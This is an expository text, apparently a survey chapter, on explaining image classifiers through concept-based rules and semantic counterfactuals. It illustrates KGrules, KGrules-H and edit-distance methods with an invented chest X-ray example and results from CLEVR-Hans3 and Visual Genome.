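Language models have largely replaced the rule-based programs for extraction. In *Instruction-Guided Lesion Segmentation for Chest X-rays with Automatically Generated Large-Scale Dataset* (2025), one open model extracts each abnormality from a MIMIC-CXR report as a six-part entry, and a second model, trained on medical text, standardises the location. Coelho de Castro and colleagues found only minor errors in GPT-4's work on the Spanish reports, such as cut-off sentences and "condensation" in place of "consolidation". But this task was easier than most, because physicians had already coded the findings in each sentence.

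Newer models read reports well. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o3 to rewrite reports in a different style without changing their medical content. Radiologists compared 480 pairs and judged that 98.8% of the rewrites would lead to the same clinical decisions. That figure excludes rewrites that o3 had already checked and rejected, and a rewrite can preserve the overall meaning but lose a detail that matters to a rule. Even so, o3 must have interpreted nearly all the findings correctly. A current model would probably have lower error rates than those in the table, most of which are for programs from 2019 to 2021.

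### Six invented X-rays

The next few sections show the calculations on one small example, in which the X-rays, their descriptions and the classifier's decisions are all invented. The classifier is supposed to flag pneumothorax. Each description is a set of concepts, without locations or degrees of certainty. "Effusion" is short for pleural effusion.

| X-ray | Description | Added by the hierarchy | Classifier's decision |
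|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | pneumothorax, drain | pleural finding, finding, device | Flagged |
| x2 | pneumothorax, drain, consolidation | pleural finding, lung opacity, finding, device | Flagged |
| x3 | effusion, drain | pleural finding, finding, device | Flagged |
| x4 | pneumothorax | pleural finding, finding | Not flagged |
| x5 | effusion | pleural finding, finding | Not flagged |
| x6 | consolidation, pacemaker | lung opacity, finding, device | Not flagged |

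The hierarchy has seven statements:

- Pneumothorax and effusion are pleural findings.
- Consolidation is a lung opacity.
- Pleural findings and lung opacities are findings.
- Chest drains and pacemakers are devices.

The positive set is therefore x1, x2 and x3. The classifier is right about four of the six X-rays. It gives a false positive on x3, which has an effusion and a drain but no recorded pneumothorax, and it misses the pneumothorax in x4. The example includes drains because doctors use them to treat pneumothorax, and classifiers can learn to rely on such devices instead of the disease.

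### When a finding is missing from the report

The description of x4 doesn't mention a drain. The patient may not have had one, or the radiologist may have left it out. Under a closed-world reading, anything missing from a description is false, so x4 has no drain. Under an open-world reading, anything missing is unknown. Description logic uses the open-world reading, which caused the difficulty with the handwritten digit one.

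Under both readings, x1, x2 and x3 have a recorded drain. Under the closed-world reading, x4, x5 and x6 have no drain, but under the open-world reading we can't be certain that any of the six X-rays lacks one. A rule with the condition "no drain" can therefore be used only under the closed-world reading, unless someone has recorded that the drain is absent.

The closed-world reading suits radiology reports poorly, especially for devices. Bustos and colleagues warn that radiologists don't systematically report pacemakers, catheters or long-standing minor conditions. Whether they do depends on the clinical question, the department that asked it and the radiologist's workload. Wu and colleagues found short reports in which the radiologist had written only that nothing had changed since the last image. Bustos and colleagues labelled such statements "unchanged" in 10,140 of their studies. The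 reader has to look up the patient's earlier report to find out what hadn't changed.

Jeong and colleagues describe a similar difference in style. Some radiologists list every normal structure, while others report only the abnormalities likely to matter. If two hospitals differ in this way, they can describe identical images differently, and a rule may then reflect how a hospital writes its reports.

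The open-world reading doesn't prevent this. If x4 did have a drain but the radiologist left it out, the classifier would appear from the recorded data to have flagged every X-ray with a drain, when it had missed one out of four. The open-world reading only prevents the missing entry from being used in a rule as evidence that there was no drain.

The best remedy is to record absences. RadGraph has a label for observations that are definitely absent, and Chest ImaGenome includes entries such as "right lung, no lung opacity". In PadChest-GR, many reports end with a sentence such as "no other significant findings", and radiologists checked that the lists of findings for abnormal studies were complete. For those studies, it is reasonable to treat a major finding as absent if the report does not mention it, though perhaps not a pacemaker. For a pneumothorax classifier, the most useful step would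 be for someone to check every image in the set and record whether it shows a drain, which is quick for a few hundred X-rays.

### Negated and uncertain mentions

Radiologists often name a condition to rule it out. Of the roughly 3.5 million observations that the RadGraph model found in MIMIC-CXR reports, it labelled 23% as definitely absent and another 8% as uncertain. A program that only searches for words would find "pneumothorax" in "No pneumothorax" and code the condition as present.

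Rafferty and colleagues give an example of a report that CheXpert, a widely used labelling program, coded as pneumonia because it misread negated phrases. Their own program deletes every sentence that starts with "no" or "there is no", and anything that follows words like "without". These rules are simple to check, but they can delete too much. The program would delete the whole sentence "No pneumothorax, but the effusion has grown", including the effusion. Some denials also contain no negative word. For example, "the pleura appear normal" rules out an effusion without naming it.

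Uncertain mentions are harder because there is no correct way to code them. One could count "possible consolidation" as present, count it as absent, or leave the X-ray out. *MI-CXR* kept only observations marked as certain, which makes sense for test questions that need clear answers. Doing the same in an explanation dataset would remove many of the borderline images that help locate the classifier's boundaries. A better option is to make "possible consolidation" its own concept and put it, together with "consolidation", under a broader concept such as "consolidation, certain or possible". The search for rules can then use whichever concept best fits the classifier's decisions.

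A level of certainty can also be assigned to the wrong finding. Chest ImaGenome applies words of doubt to everything in the same sentence, so in "Large effusion with possible consolidation", the effusion would count as doubtful even though "possible" describes only the consolidation.

### Codes that restate the class

The most obvious rule for a pneumothorax classifier is that it flags an X-ray if the radiologist recorded a pneumothorax. Let $F$ be the set of exemplars that the classifier flags and $D$ the set whose descriptions include the code for pneumothorax. The precision and recall of the rule are

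$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap D|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap D|}{|F|}$$

The rule's precision is the share of recorded pneumothoraces that the classifier flags, which doctors call the classifier's sensitivity. The rule's recall is the share of the classifier's flags that the radiologist's report supports. In the invented example, $F$ is {x1, x2, x3} and $D$ is {x1, x2, x4}, so both are two thirds. These figures are useful, but they measure the classifier's accuracy, not how it reaches its decisions. If the classifier were perfectly accurate, the rule would always hold but still wouldn't explain those decisions.

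The problem is harder to spot when the code has another name. Rafferty and colleagues' phrase list has a concept called "absent lung markings", a sign of pneumothorax visible on the image, but the phrases that count towards it include "pneumothorax". A rule that appears to show the classifier responding to a visible sign might only show that the classifier agrees with the report's diagnosis. "Pneumonitis" has the same problem because its phrases include "pneumonia". In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), Rafferty and colleagues take both the concepts and the classes from the same reports, so some of the agreement between them comes from the wording.

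It is better to keep the code for pneumothorax in the vocabulary and compare X-rays that share it than to delete the code. Suppose a classifier detects pneumothorax perfectly, on a set of images where most patients with a pneumothorax also have a drain. Without the code, the best available rule may well be about drains, which would make a sound classifier look faulty. In the example, x1, x2 and x4 all show a pneumothorax, but the classifier flagged only x1 and x2. The code cannot account for that difference, so the explanation has to come from something else in the descriptions.

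## Finding rules that match the classifier's decisions

Once the images have descriptions and the classifier has made its decisions, the next step is to look for a condition that holds for the descriptions in the positive set and for no others. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, using an existing program, DL-Learner. The program takes a knowledge base and lists of positive and negative examples, and searches for short logical conditions that all the positive examples meet and none of the negative ones do.

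Their main test used six photographs from ADE20K, a collection of 20,000 annotated scenes. Three photographs of outdoor warehouses were the positive examples, and three of indoor warehouses were the negative ones. The experiment used the dataset's own scene labels in place of a classifier's decisions, so it involved no neural network. The researchers kept three to nine annotated objects per photograph and linked them to SUMO, a general ontology of about 25,000 terms.

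DL-Learner returned ten conditions. Some repeated the annotations, such as "contains a window" and "contains a road". Others used broader terms from SUMO, such as "contains a land area". Two conditions, "contains no floor" and "contains no ceiling", hold only if anything missing from the annotations is really absent. The oddest was "contains a self-connected object", an object that does not consist of separate parts. It works because SUMO classes roads as self-connected objects, although most people would call a shelf self-connected too.

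Six photographs are too few to choose between these conditions. The other tests were also small, and two of them show how easily a condition can depend on the particular sample. DL-Learner separated mountains from warehouses and workrooms by "contains a body of water", because all four mountain photographs happened to show a river or a lake. It separated markets from warehouses and workrooms by "contains a sentient agent", which worked only because the annotations left out a man driving a forklift in one of the warehouses.

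### Rules as database queries

The Athens group turned the task into one that database researchers had already studied. In their notation, a rule looks like this:

$$\text{Exemplar}(x),\ \text{depicts}(x,y),\ \text{animal}(y) \rightarrow \text{DesertRoad}(x)$$

In words, if $x$ is an exemplar that depicts some $y$, and $y$ is an animal, then the classifier assigns $x$ to "desert road". The part before the arrow is also a database query for all exemplars that depict an animal. The researcher already has the answers (the positive set) and needs a query that returns them, which is the reverse of how people normally use a database. Database researchers call this query reverse engineering, and they developed it for people who can't write queries but can give examples of the results they want.

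An exemplar counts as an answer only if the conditions follow from its description and the hierarchy, so the search uses the open-world reading. Let $Q$ be the set of answers and $F$ the positive set. Dervakos and colleagues call a rule correct if it follows logically from the knowledge base together with the classifier's decisions on the exemplars. They proved that this is the case exactly when

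$$Q \subseteq F$$

To check a rule, it is therefore enough to run the query and see whether any answer lies outside the positive set.

"Correct" is a weaker word here than in ordinary use. A rule that matches a single image is correct if the classifier assigned that image to the class. The rule may also miss nearly all of the class, and its conditions may have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Liartis and colleagues therefore score each rule by its precision and recall, as with the pneumothorax code in the previous section but with $Q$ in place of $D$. They also calculate its degree, which combines the two:

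$$\text{degree} = \frac{|F \cap Q|}{|F \cup Q|}$$

The degree equals 1 only if the rule matches the positive set exactly. Answers outside the positive set are exceptions to the rule, and a correct rule has none.

A rule with a recall of 1 is useful even if it has many exceptions, because it gives a condition that every image in the class meets. If the rule is "contains a large cube", then the classifier assigned no image to the class unless its description included a large cube.

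### The rules for the six X-rays

In the invented example, the classifier flagged x1, x2 and x3. These are six of the possible rules:

| Condition | X-rays matched | Precision | Recall | Degree | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Pleural finding and device | x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Pneumothorax and drain | x1, x2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | None |
| Device | x1, x2, x3, x6 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | x6 |
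| Pleural finding | x1, x2, x3, x4, x5 | 3/5 | 1 | 3/5 | x4, x5 |
| Pneumothorax | x1, x2, x4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | x4 |

For "pneumothorax", four X-rays are either matched or flagged, and two are both, which gives a degree of 1/2.

The first two rules both match the classifier's decisions perfectly, but they describe different faults. The rule "drain" would mean that the classifier responds to chest drains, while "pleural finding and device" would mean that it responds to disease around the lung, but only when the image also shows a device. These six X-rays can't distinguish the two explanations, because every device in a patient with a pleural finding is a drain.

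An X-ray with a pneumothorax and a pacemaker but no drain would show which of the two rules matches the classifier better. If the classifier flags it, the recall of "drain" falls to 3/4 and the other rule stays perfect. If the classifier doesn't flag it, "drain" stays perfect and the precision of the other rule falls to 3/4. Someone would have to look at the image to confirm that there is no drain, since reports often leave out devices.

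Dervakos and colleagues found that adding a few well-chosen images can make a large difference to which rules the search finds. They used CLEVR-Hans3, the set of computer-rendered solids, and treated the true classes as the classifier's decisions, so they knew which rules the search should find. The search found the definitions of all three classes when the explanation dataset had 600 images or more, but only two with 40. When they chose the images deliberately, sets of 43 and 82 were enough to find all three. The most useful images had similar descriptions but different classes, like the X-ray with the pacemaker.

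### Why the search is hard

The X-ray example has nine terms, counting the broader ones, so a program can try all 511 possible combinations. Scene graphs have far more possible queries, because a condition can follow one relation after another, as in a car along a road beside a field. These chains can be any length, so the number of queries can be infinite. A given set of images may have no query that matches it exactly, or infinitely many. Finding the answers to even one complicated query can take a very long time.

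The first program from Dervakos and colleagues, KGrules, made the search finite by limiting how many relations could follow one another and by ruling out loops. This still leaves a great many queries. With $C$ concepts and $R$ relations, the number of queries that involve $k$ things (the image itself and $k-1$ objects) is of the order of

$$2^{kC} \cdot 4^{(k-1)R}$$

The desert set has 1,155 concepts and 226 relations, which allow $2^{2762}$ possible queries even for an image and a single object. Most of these queries match no image, and the program can skip every longer version of a query that matches none. Within its limits, KGrules is guaranteed to find a rule as good as any correct one. However, its running time grows exponentially, so it becomes impractical as descriptions get richer.

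### Building rules by merging descriptions

The newer program from Liartis and colleagues, KGrules-H, starts from the images in the positive set and combines their descriptions:

1. Add every broader term from the hierarchy to the descriptions, as in the third column of the X-ray table in the previous section.
2. Turn the full description of each image in the positive set into a query. This is the image's most specific query. It contains everything in the description, so it matches as few other images as possible.
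3. Find the two queries that are most alike.
4. Merge them into a more general query that matches everything that either of them matched. Save the new query as a candidate rule, and let it replace the two old ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only one query is left.

A positive set of $n$ images gives $n-1$ candidate rules. The early ones tend to have high precision and low recall, and the later ones the reverse. Liartis and colleagues calculate the three scores for each rule and leave the choice to the user.

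Step 1 is impossible for some ontologies because their hierarchies imply infinitely many further statements. Simple lists of "is a kind of" relations, such as those from WordNet, don't have this problem.

To compare two queries in step 3, the program pairs each thing in one query with its closest counterpart in the other. It then counts the labels and relations that the counterpart lacks. If $\delta(v,w)$ is this count for $v$ and its possible counterpart $w$, the dissimilarity of $q_1$ and $q_2$ is

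$$\sum_{v \in q_1} \min_{w \in q_2} \delta(v,w) + \sum_{w \in q_2} \min_{v \in q_1} \delta(w,v)$$

An X-ray description is only a set of terms, so this is the number of terms that appear in one description but not the other. X-rays x1 and x2 differ by two terms, "consolidation" and "lung opacity". X-rays x1 and x3 also differ by two, "pneumothorax" and "effusion", and x2 and x3 differ by all four.

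Candidate pairs therefore tie for the first merger. If the program merges x1 and x2, it keeps the terms they share, which amount to "pneumothorax and drain". Merging this with x3 removes "pneumothorax" and leaves drain, device, pleural finding and finding. Every drain is a device and every pleural finding is a finding, so the final rule simplifies to "drain and pleural finding". If the program starts with x1 and x3 instead, it reaches this rule one step earlier.

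This rule is also perfect, but it differs from the two perfect rules in the table. KGrules-H does not use the images outside the positive set while it builds the rules, so it keeps everything the flagged X-rays share, whether or not it helps to distinguish them from the rest. A user who reads only the final rule might conclude that the classifier needs both a drain and a pleural finding. A user can check this by deleting conditions one at a time, or replacing them with broader ones, and seeing whether the scores change. Here, deleting "pleural finding" or replacing "drain" with "device" gives the two rules in the table.

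### Two ways to merge

Merging scene graphs is more complicated because the program has to match the objects in one image to those in the other. Liartis and colleagues tried two methods.

The first finds the query least common subsumer (QLCS), which is the most specific query that covers both of the old ones. It pairs everything in one description with everything in the other and keeps the labels that the two members of a pair share. In the cough example, there are four ways to pair the findings of the third and fourth patients:

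| Third patient | Fourth patient | Most specific shared label |
|---|---|---|
| Sore throat | Sore throat | Sore throat |
| Sore throat | Dry cough | Finding |
| Dyspnoea | Sore throat | Finding |
| Dyspnoea | Dry cough | Lung finding |

The two pairs that share only "finding" add nothing, since a sore throat is already a finding. Removing them leaves "sore throat and lung finding", the rule from the first section.

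If any query matches the positive set exactly, the last query the program produces will too. Otherwise, the last query has the fewest exceptions possible for a rule that matches the whole positive set. This is guaranteed because any rule that matches every image in the set must be at least as general as the most specific one that does. The guarantee doesn't cover the earlier rules, which depend on the order of the mergers.

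The drawback is that merged queries grow quickly. A desert photograph has about 23 objects, so merging two photographs gives about 530 pairs, and merging the result with a third could give about 12,000. Many pairs are redundant, but no known method finds the shortest equivalent query quickly in every case. The program uses a shortcut that deletes an object from the query if another object there has all the same labels and relations. If this isn't enough, a variant called KGrules-HT discards any merged query larger than a limit the user sets. It runs much faster but loses the guarantee, and it may return nothing if the limit is too low.

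The second method, greedy matching, pairs each object with at most one object in the other description. At every step, it chooses the pair that adds the most shared conditions. The result is never larger than the smaller of the two queries, but it can omit facts that the two descriptions share. Suppose one photograph shows a red car and another shows a red ball and a blue car. Both contain something red and both contain a car, and the QLCS keeps both facts. Greedy matching pairs the red car with either the ball or the blue car, so it keeps only one of these facts.

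### A planted fault: the grey cube

CLEVR-Hans3 is a good test because its makers built known faults into it. An image belongs to class 1 if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training images for this class but can be any colour in the test images. Class 2 has a similar fault involving metal spheres, and class 3 has none.

Liartis and colleagues trained a ResNet34 network on these images. It was right on 99.4% of the validation images, which have the same fault as the training images. However, it recognised only 118 of the 750 test images that belong to class 1. Including mistakes from the other classes, it assigned 125 test images to class 1, and these were the positive set. They used KGrules-H with the QLCS, then edited the best rule by hand:

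| Conditions | Matched images assigned to class 1 | Other matched images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large grey cube, large cylinder, large metal object | 83 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| The same without "grey" | 108 | 547 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| The same without the large metal object | 93 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The classifier assigned all 83 images that match the full rule to class 1. Without "grey", the rule matches 572 more images, and the classifier assigned only 25 of them (4%) to class 1. Because the test images have cubes of random colours, nothing else should differ systematically between the two groups. The comparison is therefore close to a real experiment on colour, which is stronger evidence than is available for most rules.

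The metal object turned out to be irrelevant, and the rule was better without it. Liartis and colleagues write that the shorter rule returned almost the entire class, but this overstates the result, since it returned 93 of 125 images. Its degree of 0.74 is still higher than the 0.66 of the best rule the program found for the class. The program showed the same weakness in the X-ray example, where it kept a condition only because the merged images happened to share it.

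For class 3, the rule with the highest degree was the true definition of the class, a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere. It matched 750 images and had only two exceptions, which each contained a large grey cube and which the classifier had assigned to class 1. The best rule without exceptions listed five objects and had a recall of only 0.42, so requiring a precision of 1 would have excluded the simpler and better explanation.

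The rules for class 2 were the weakest. The positive set had 1,247 images, of which 511 really belonged to class 1. The network had to assign every image to one of the three classes, so images that it did not put in class 1 had to go into another class. No short rule is likely to describe such a mixed group well. The best one, "a metal cube and a small metal object", had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.80.

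The older KGrules program had also included a large grey object in its rule for class 1. Dervakos and colleagues compared it with two established methods, RuleMatrix and Skope-Rules, on 100 images. They measured fidelity, the share of images on which the rules and the classifier agree.

| Method | Fidelity | Number of rules | Average conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGrules | 85.1% | 4 | 5 |
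| Skope-Rules | 77.2% | 20 | 3 |
| RuleMatrix | 58.1% | 42 | 2 |

The established methods need a table with one row per image, so each object must have its own columns. A grey cube listed first and a grey cube listed fourth then count as unrelated facts, and each needs a separate rule. Queries have an advantage here because they can require that the image contain a grey cube somewhere. The size of the advantage is less certain, because Dervakos and colleagues selected the 100 images so that their own program would recover the true class definitions.

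### Giraffes, roads and surfboards

For the 273 desert photographs from Visual Genome, the QLCS produced queries that were too large to shorten, so Liartis and colleagues used greedy matching. These were the best rules by each measure:

| Class and measure | The photograph shows | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, precision | A field, a natural object, a giraffe, a body part and a woody plant | 1.00 | 0.12 |
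| Desert road, recall | An organism | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Desert road, degree | An animal | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Desert sand, precision | An instrumentality, a road, a communication, the sky and a tree | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Desert sand, recall | A physical entity | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Desert sand, degree | An instrumentality and a road | 0.92 | 0.56 |

"Instrumentality" is WordNet's term for man-made things that serve a purpose, such as vehicles. "Communication" covers signs and writing, including licence plates.

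The classifier assigned 51% of these photographs to "desert road", so a rule that matched every photograph would have a precision of 0.51. "A physical entity" is such a rule, and "an organism" is hardly more precise. "An animal", at 0.72, has a real association with the classifier's decision, and "an instrumentality and a road" has a strong one. The two rules with perfect precision match only 16 photographs each, and with so many concepts to choose from, a rule with five conditions could fit that few by chance.

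The associations are the opposite of what the class names suggest. The classifier tended to label photographs with roads and vehicles "desert sand" and photographs with animals, especially giraffes, "desert road". As a check, Liartis and colleagues made heat maps with Score-CAM, a saliency method that covers parts of an image and measures the effect on the score. In several examples, the maps highlighted the animals in "desert road" photographs and the roads and vehicles in "desert sand" ones. In another "desert road" photograph, the dry grass seemed to matter more than the giraffe.

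Liartis and colleagues suspect that many training images had the wrong label. They think photographs of desert roads may have been labelled as sand, and photographs of desert vegetation as roads. They point out that the classifier's second most common confusion was between "desert sand" and "desert vegetation".

Alternatively, the photographs may have been labelled correctly but the class names put in the wrong order. In alphabetical order, the three desert classes are road, sand and vegetation. If each had been given the next one's name, and the last had been given the first's, roads would be classified as "desert sand", sand as "desert vegetation", and vegetation, with its giraffes, as "desert road". This would explain the rules and both confusions without many separate labelling mistakes. It would be easy to check by giving the classifier a few photographs of bare dunes.

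By reading a few lines of rules instead of hundreds of heat maps, the researchers found a fault they had not been looking for. The relations between objects in the scene graphs contributed little. None of the six rules in the table uses one, although the second most precise rule for "desert sand" includes a motor vehicle "along" a road.

Relations were more useful when Dervakos and colleagues explained three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They grouped ImageNet's animal classes into domestic, wild and aquatic, and corrected the descriptions of 100 Visual Genome images by hand. For one network, the best correct rule for "domestic" required an animal wearing an artifact, which covers both a dog with a collar and a cat with a bow tie. A rule that required an animal and a collar matched fewer images.

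The same network's rule for "aquatic" was "a surfboard". Dervakos and colleagues suggest that the network responds to the sea around the surfers, and they report that further investigation supported this. Another network's rule for "wild" was "an ear, a plant and a nose". This rule reflected the descriptions, in which annotators had recorded ears and noses for some animals but not for others.

### Comparison on a table of mushrooms

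Liartis and colleagues compared KGrules-H with methods that work only on tables, using the mushroom table from their experiment on sample size. It has 8,124 rows with 22 properties each and no relations, so merging two rows means keeping the properties they share. The classifier was a small neural network that made no mistakes.

To turn the candidate rules into a short list, they considered only correct ones. They took the rule that matched the most rows, then kept adding the rule that matched the most rows not yet covered. This table shows the fidelity on new rows, with the average number of conditions per rule in brackets:

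| Rows used to find rules | KGrules-H | KGrules | RuleMatrix | Skope-Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.7% (14) | 97.6% (5) | 94.5% (2) | 97.0% (2) |
| 200 | 93.4% (14) | 98.4% (5) | 97.8% (2) | 98.5% (2) |
| 600 | 99.6% (13.3) | 99.4% (4) | 99.4% (1) | 98.5% (2) |
| 1,000 | 100% (14.2) | 99.6% (6.6) | 99.9% (1.3) | 98.5% (2.3) |
| 4,000 | 100% (14.2) | 99.7% (5.8) | 100% (1.4) | 96.9% (2) |

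KGrules-H was the least accurate method on small samples and as accurate as any on large ones. It was also fast, taking 1.7 seconds with 1,000 rows, while RuleMatrix took 11.1. But its rules were much harder to read. With 4,000 rows, KGrules-H needed 10 rules with a total of about 142 conditions, while RuleMatrix matched the classifier just as well with 7 rules and about 10 conditions. There is little reason to prefer KGrules-H for data that already fits in a table. The argument for using it is that descriptions of images contain objects, relations and a hierarchy that a table can't easily hold.

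### Newer methods

In *Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers Using Knowledge Graphs*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Dervakos and colleagues (2024) keep the Athens group's basic approach of expressing rules as queries. They argue that the same classifier can be explained at different levels for different readers. Other groups have since addressed some of the method's weaknesses.

*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) reduces the work of describing images by requiring descriptions for only some of them. For each new image, a program finds a similar one whose parts are already labeled, such as an image of a bird in the same position, and copies those labels to the new image. The method then finds several explanations for each decision in terms of these parts and searches for a short combination that covers the classifier's decisions on the whole dataset.

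A long list of rules is also tiring to read. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) keeps the explanations in a database and lets people ask about them in plain English, for example what share of the bedroom explanations include both a bed and a wall. A language model translates each question into a database query. For a classifier of ADE20K scenes, 95.2% of the queries from a small open model trained for the task returned the right result, compared with 74.4% for a simple program that looked for set phrases. On a second dataset with different objects, the model scored 89.6%. The researchers generated the test questions from the same 24 patterns as the training questions, and real users will be less predictable. Adding spelling mistakes lowered the success rate to 79.6%. These figures also measure only whether the answers match the database, not whether the explanations in it are true.

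The rules from KGrules-H cannot include absences, which is why they failed for the handwritten digit one. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FLUENT, whose rules can require some concepts, accept alternatives for others, and require that certain concepts be absent. Experts write the rules beforehand, and the system ranks them by how well they account for a given decision, allowing for errors in detecting the concepts. This keeps the rules readable, but the ranking can only include explanations that an expert has already thought of. For the pneumothorax classifier, someone would have to suspect that it relied on chest drains before a rule about them could appear.

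In *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026), a multimodal language model names the things in an image without starting from a fixed vocabulary or existing descriptions. A second program finds their outlines, and a third removes each one and fills in the gap. The drop in the classifier's confidence shows how much it relied on that part of the image. The results go into an ontology, so users can find which concepts matter most for a class across many images.

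In one of their examples, removing what the model had labeled "parrot" or "plumage" greatly reduced the classifier's confidence that the image showed a macaw, while removing the beak or the eye had little effect. This is probably partly due to size, since removing the parrot removes nearly the whole bird. Still, changing an image can help distinguish between explanations that fit a fixed set of images equally well. If someone could cleanly erase the drain from x1 and the classifier still flagged x1, "drain" could not be the whole explanation.

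## Finding the smallest change of description that changes the decision

A rule covers a whole class, but a doctor may want to know about one decision, such as why the classifier missed the pneumothorax in x4. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the decision to change. Filandrianos and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who asks what they would have to change to get a loan that an AI model has refused.

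A semantic counterfactual is the smallest change to an image's description that turns it into the description of an image classified differently. The second image is a real exemplar, so the search compares existing images instead of creating new ones. The smallest change in pixels is rarely a useful explanation. Dervakos and colleagues point out that it may be an adversarial example, which looks the same as the original to a person but gets a different decision, so they measure the change in the description instead.

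### What each edit costs

In the simplest version, from Filandrianos and colleagues, a description is a set of concepts, and an edit replaces, deletes or inserts one concept. The cost of each edit comes from the hierarchy, which can be drawn as a network with a line between each concept and the one directly above it, and a single point $\top$ at the top that covers everything. Let $d(a,b)$ be the number of lines on the shortest path between two points $a$ and $b$.

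- Replacing $a$ with $b$ costs $d(a,b)$.
- Deleting $a$ costs $d(a,\top)$.
- Inserting $b$ costs $d(\top,b)$.

In one example, cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, and mammals and insects are animals. Replacing a cat with a dog takes 2 steps, up to "mammal" and down again. Replacing a cat with an ant takes 4. Inserting "cat" counts as 3 steps but inserting "animal" counts as only 1, so more specific additions are larger changes.

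The hierarchy for the six invented X-rays gives these costs:

| Edit | Path | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Insert or delete a drain | Drain, device, top | 2 |
| Insert or delete a pneumothorax | Pneumothorax, pleural finding, finding, top | 3 |
| Replace a pacemaker with a drain | Pacemaker, device, drain | 2 |
| Replace an effusion with a pneumothorax | Effusion, pleural finding, pneumothorax | 2 |
| Replace a consolidation with a pneumothorax | Consolidation, lung opacity, finding, pleural finding, pneumothorax | 4 |

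Inserting or deleting an effusion or a consolidation also costs 3.

These numbers depend on how the vocabulary is organised. If the hierarchy had a level called "tube" between drains and devices, adding a drain would count as 3 instead of 2, although the X-rays would be the same. The numbers also don't measure how different two findings look. A pneumothorax is dark on an X-ray and an effusion is white, but swapping them counts as only 2 because both are pleural findings. An effusion and a consolidation are both white and can be hard to tell apart, yet swapping them counts as 4.

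Users can adjust the costs. Filandrianos and colleagues allow a different weight on each line of the hierarchy, and Dervakos and colleagues allow an infinite cost for edits that are impossible in practice, such as replacing "old" with "young". A loan applicant, for example, can't become younger. Forbidding that replacement may not be enough, because the program could delete "old" and insert "young" as separate edits, which the user would also have to forbid.

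Forbidding edits is useful even though patients don't need advice on getting their X-rays flagged. If a user forbids any change to the findings, the program can only compare X-rays that show the same disease, so any difference in the decision must accompany a difference in something other than the disease.

### Matching two descriptions

There are usually several ways to turn one description into another. To get from {cat, insect} to {animal}, one can replace the cat with an animal (2) and delete the insect (2), or delete the cat (3) and replace the insect with an animal (1). Both total 4, so the edit distance is 4.

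In general, the program first removes the concepts that the two sets share. It then pairs each remaining concept in the first set with one in the second, or with $\top$ if it is to be deleted. Concepts left over in the second set are also paired with $\top$, as insertions. The edit distance is the total for the cheapest pairing:

$$D(A,B) = \min_{\text{pairings}} \; \sum_{(a,b)} d(a,b)$$

This is called minimum-cost matching. Two sets of ten concepts have more than 3.6 million complete pairings, but the program doesn't have to try them all. The cost of pairing "cat" with "dog" is 2 however the other concepts are paired, and standard algorithms use this independence to quickly find the complete pairing with the lowest total cost.

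For the X-rays, only the terms in the original descriptions take part. The broader terms affect the result through the costs. These are the distances from each unflagged X-ray to each flagged one:

| From | To x1 (pneumothorax, drain) | To x2 (pneumothorax, drain, consolidation) | To x3 (effusion, drain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x4 (pneumothorax) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| x5 (effusion) | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| x6 (consolidation, pacemaker) | 6 | 5 | 6 |

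For x4, the nearest flagged X-ray is x1, and the only edit is to add a drain. This suggests that the classifier missed the pneumothorax because there was no drain. For x5, the nearest is x3, and the only edit is again to add a drain. This pair is more revealing because neither X-ray has a recorded pneumothorax.

The counterfactual for x6 is harder to interpret. The nearest flagged X-ray is x2, and reaching it means replacing the pacemaker with a drain (distance 2) and adding a pneumothorax (distance 3). The calculation doesn't show whether both edits matter to the decision. If the user forbids any change to the findings, x6 has no counterfactual, because no flagged X-ray has consolidation as its only finding.

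The X-ray with a pneumothorax and a pacemaker, which would distinguish the two perfect rules, would also be a useful exemplar here. If the classifier doesn't flag it, its counterfactual is x1, reached by a single edit that replaces the pacemaker with a drain. If the classifier does flag it, it becomes the nearest flagged X-ray to x6, at an edit distance of 4, and the explanation for x6 no longer includes a drain. A counterfactual can therefore change when someone adds an image to the set, even if the classifier stays the same.

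### Taking the classifier's scores into account

The 2022 method also uses how strongly the classifier's output changes. If $F(a)$ is the classifier's output for image $a$, going from $a$ to $b$ costs

$$\frac{D(a,b)}{|F(a)-F(b)|}$$

The program gives a lower score to a small change of description that comes with a large change of output. It then looks for the route to the desired class with the lowest total score, and this route may pass through other images. In one example from Filandrianos and colleagues, the route from a bedroom to a "computer room" had two steps. The first added a person, and the second added two more people and two more laptops.

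The formula doesn't favour gradual steps, although the paper describes this route as a smooth transition. A detour never changes the description less in total than the direct step does, so the formula can favour a detour only if at least one of its steps changes the output more than the direct step would. For the six X-rays, where the classifier gives only a yes or a no, the direct step is always at least as good as a detour.

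### Adding up the edits

A single counterfactual may reflect a chance difference between two images. Filandrianos and colleagues therefore find one for every image in a chosen group and count the edits. The importance of a concept is

$$\frac{\text{times introduced} - \text{times removed}}{\text{number of images in the group}}$$

where a replacement counts as one removal and one introduction. For the three unflagged X-rays, the counterfactuals introduce a drain three times, so its importance is 1. They introduce a pneumothorax once, which gives 1/3, and remove a pacemaker once, which gives −1/3.

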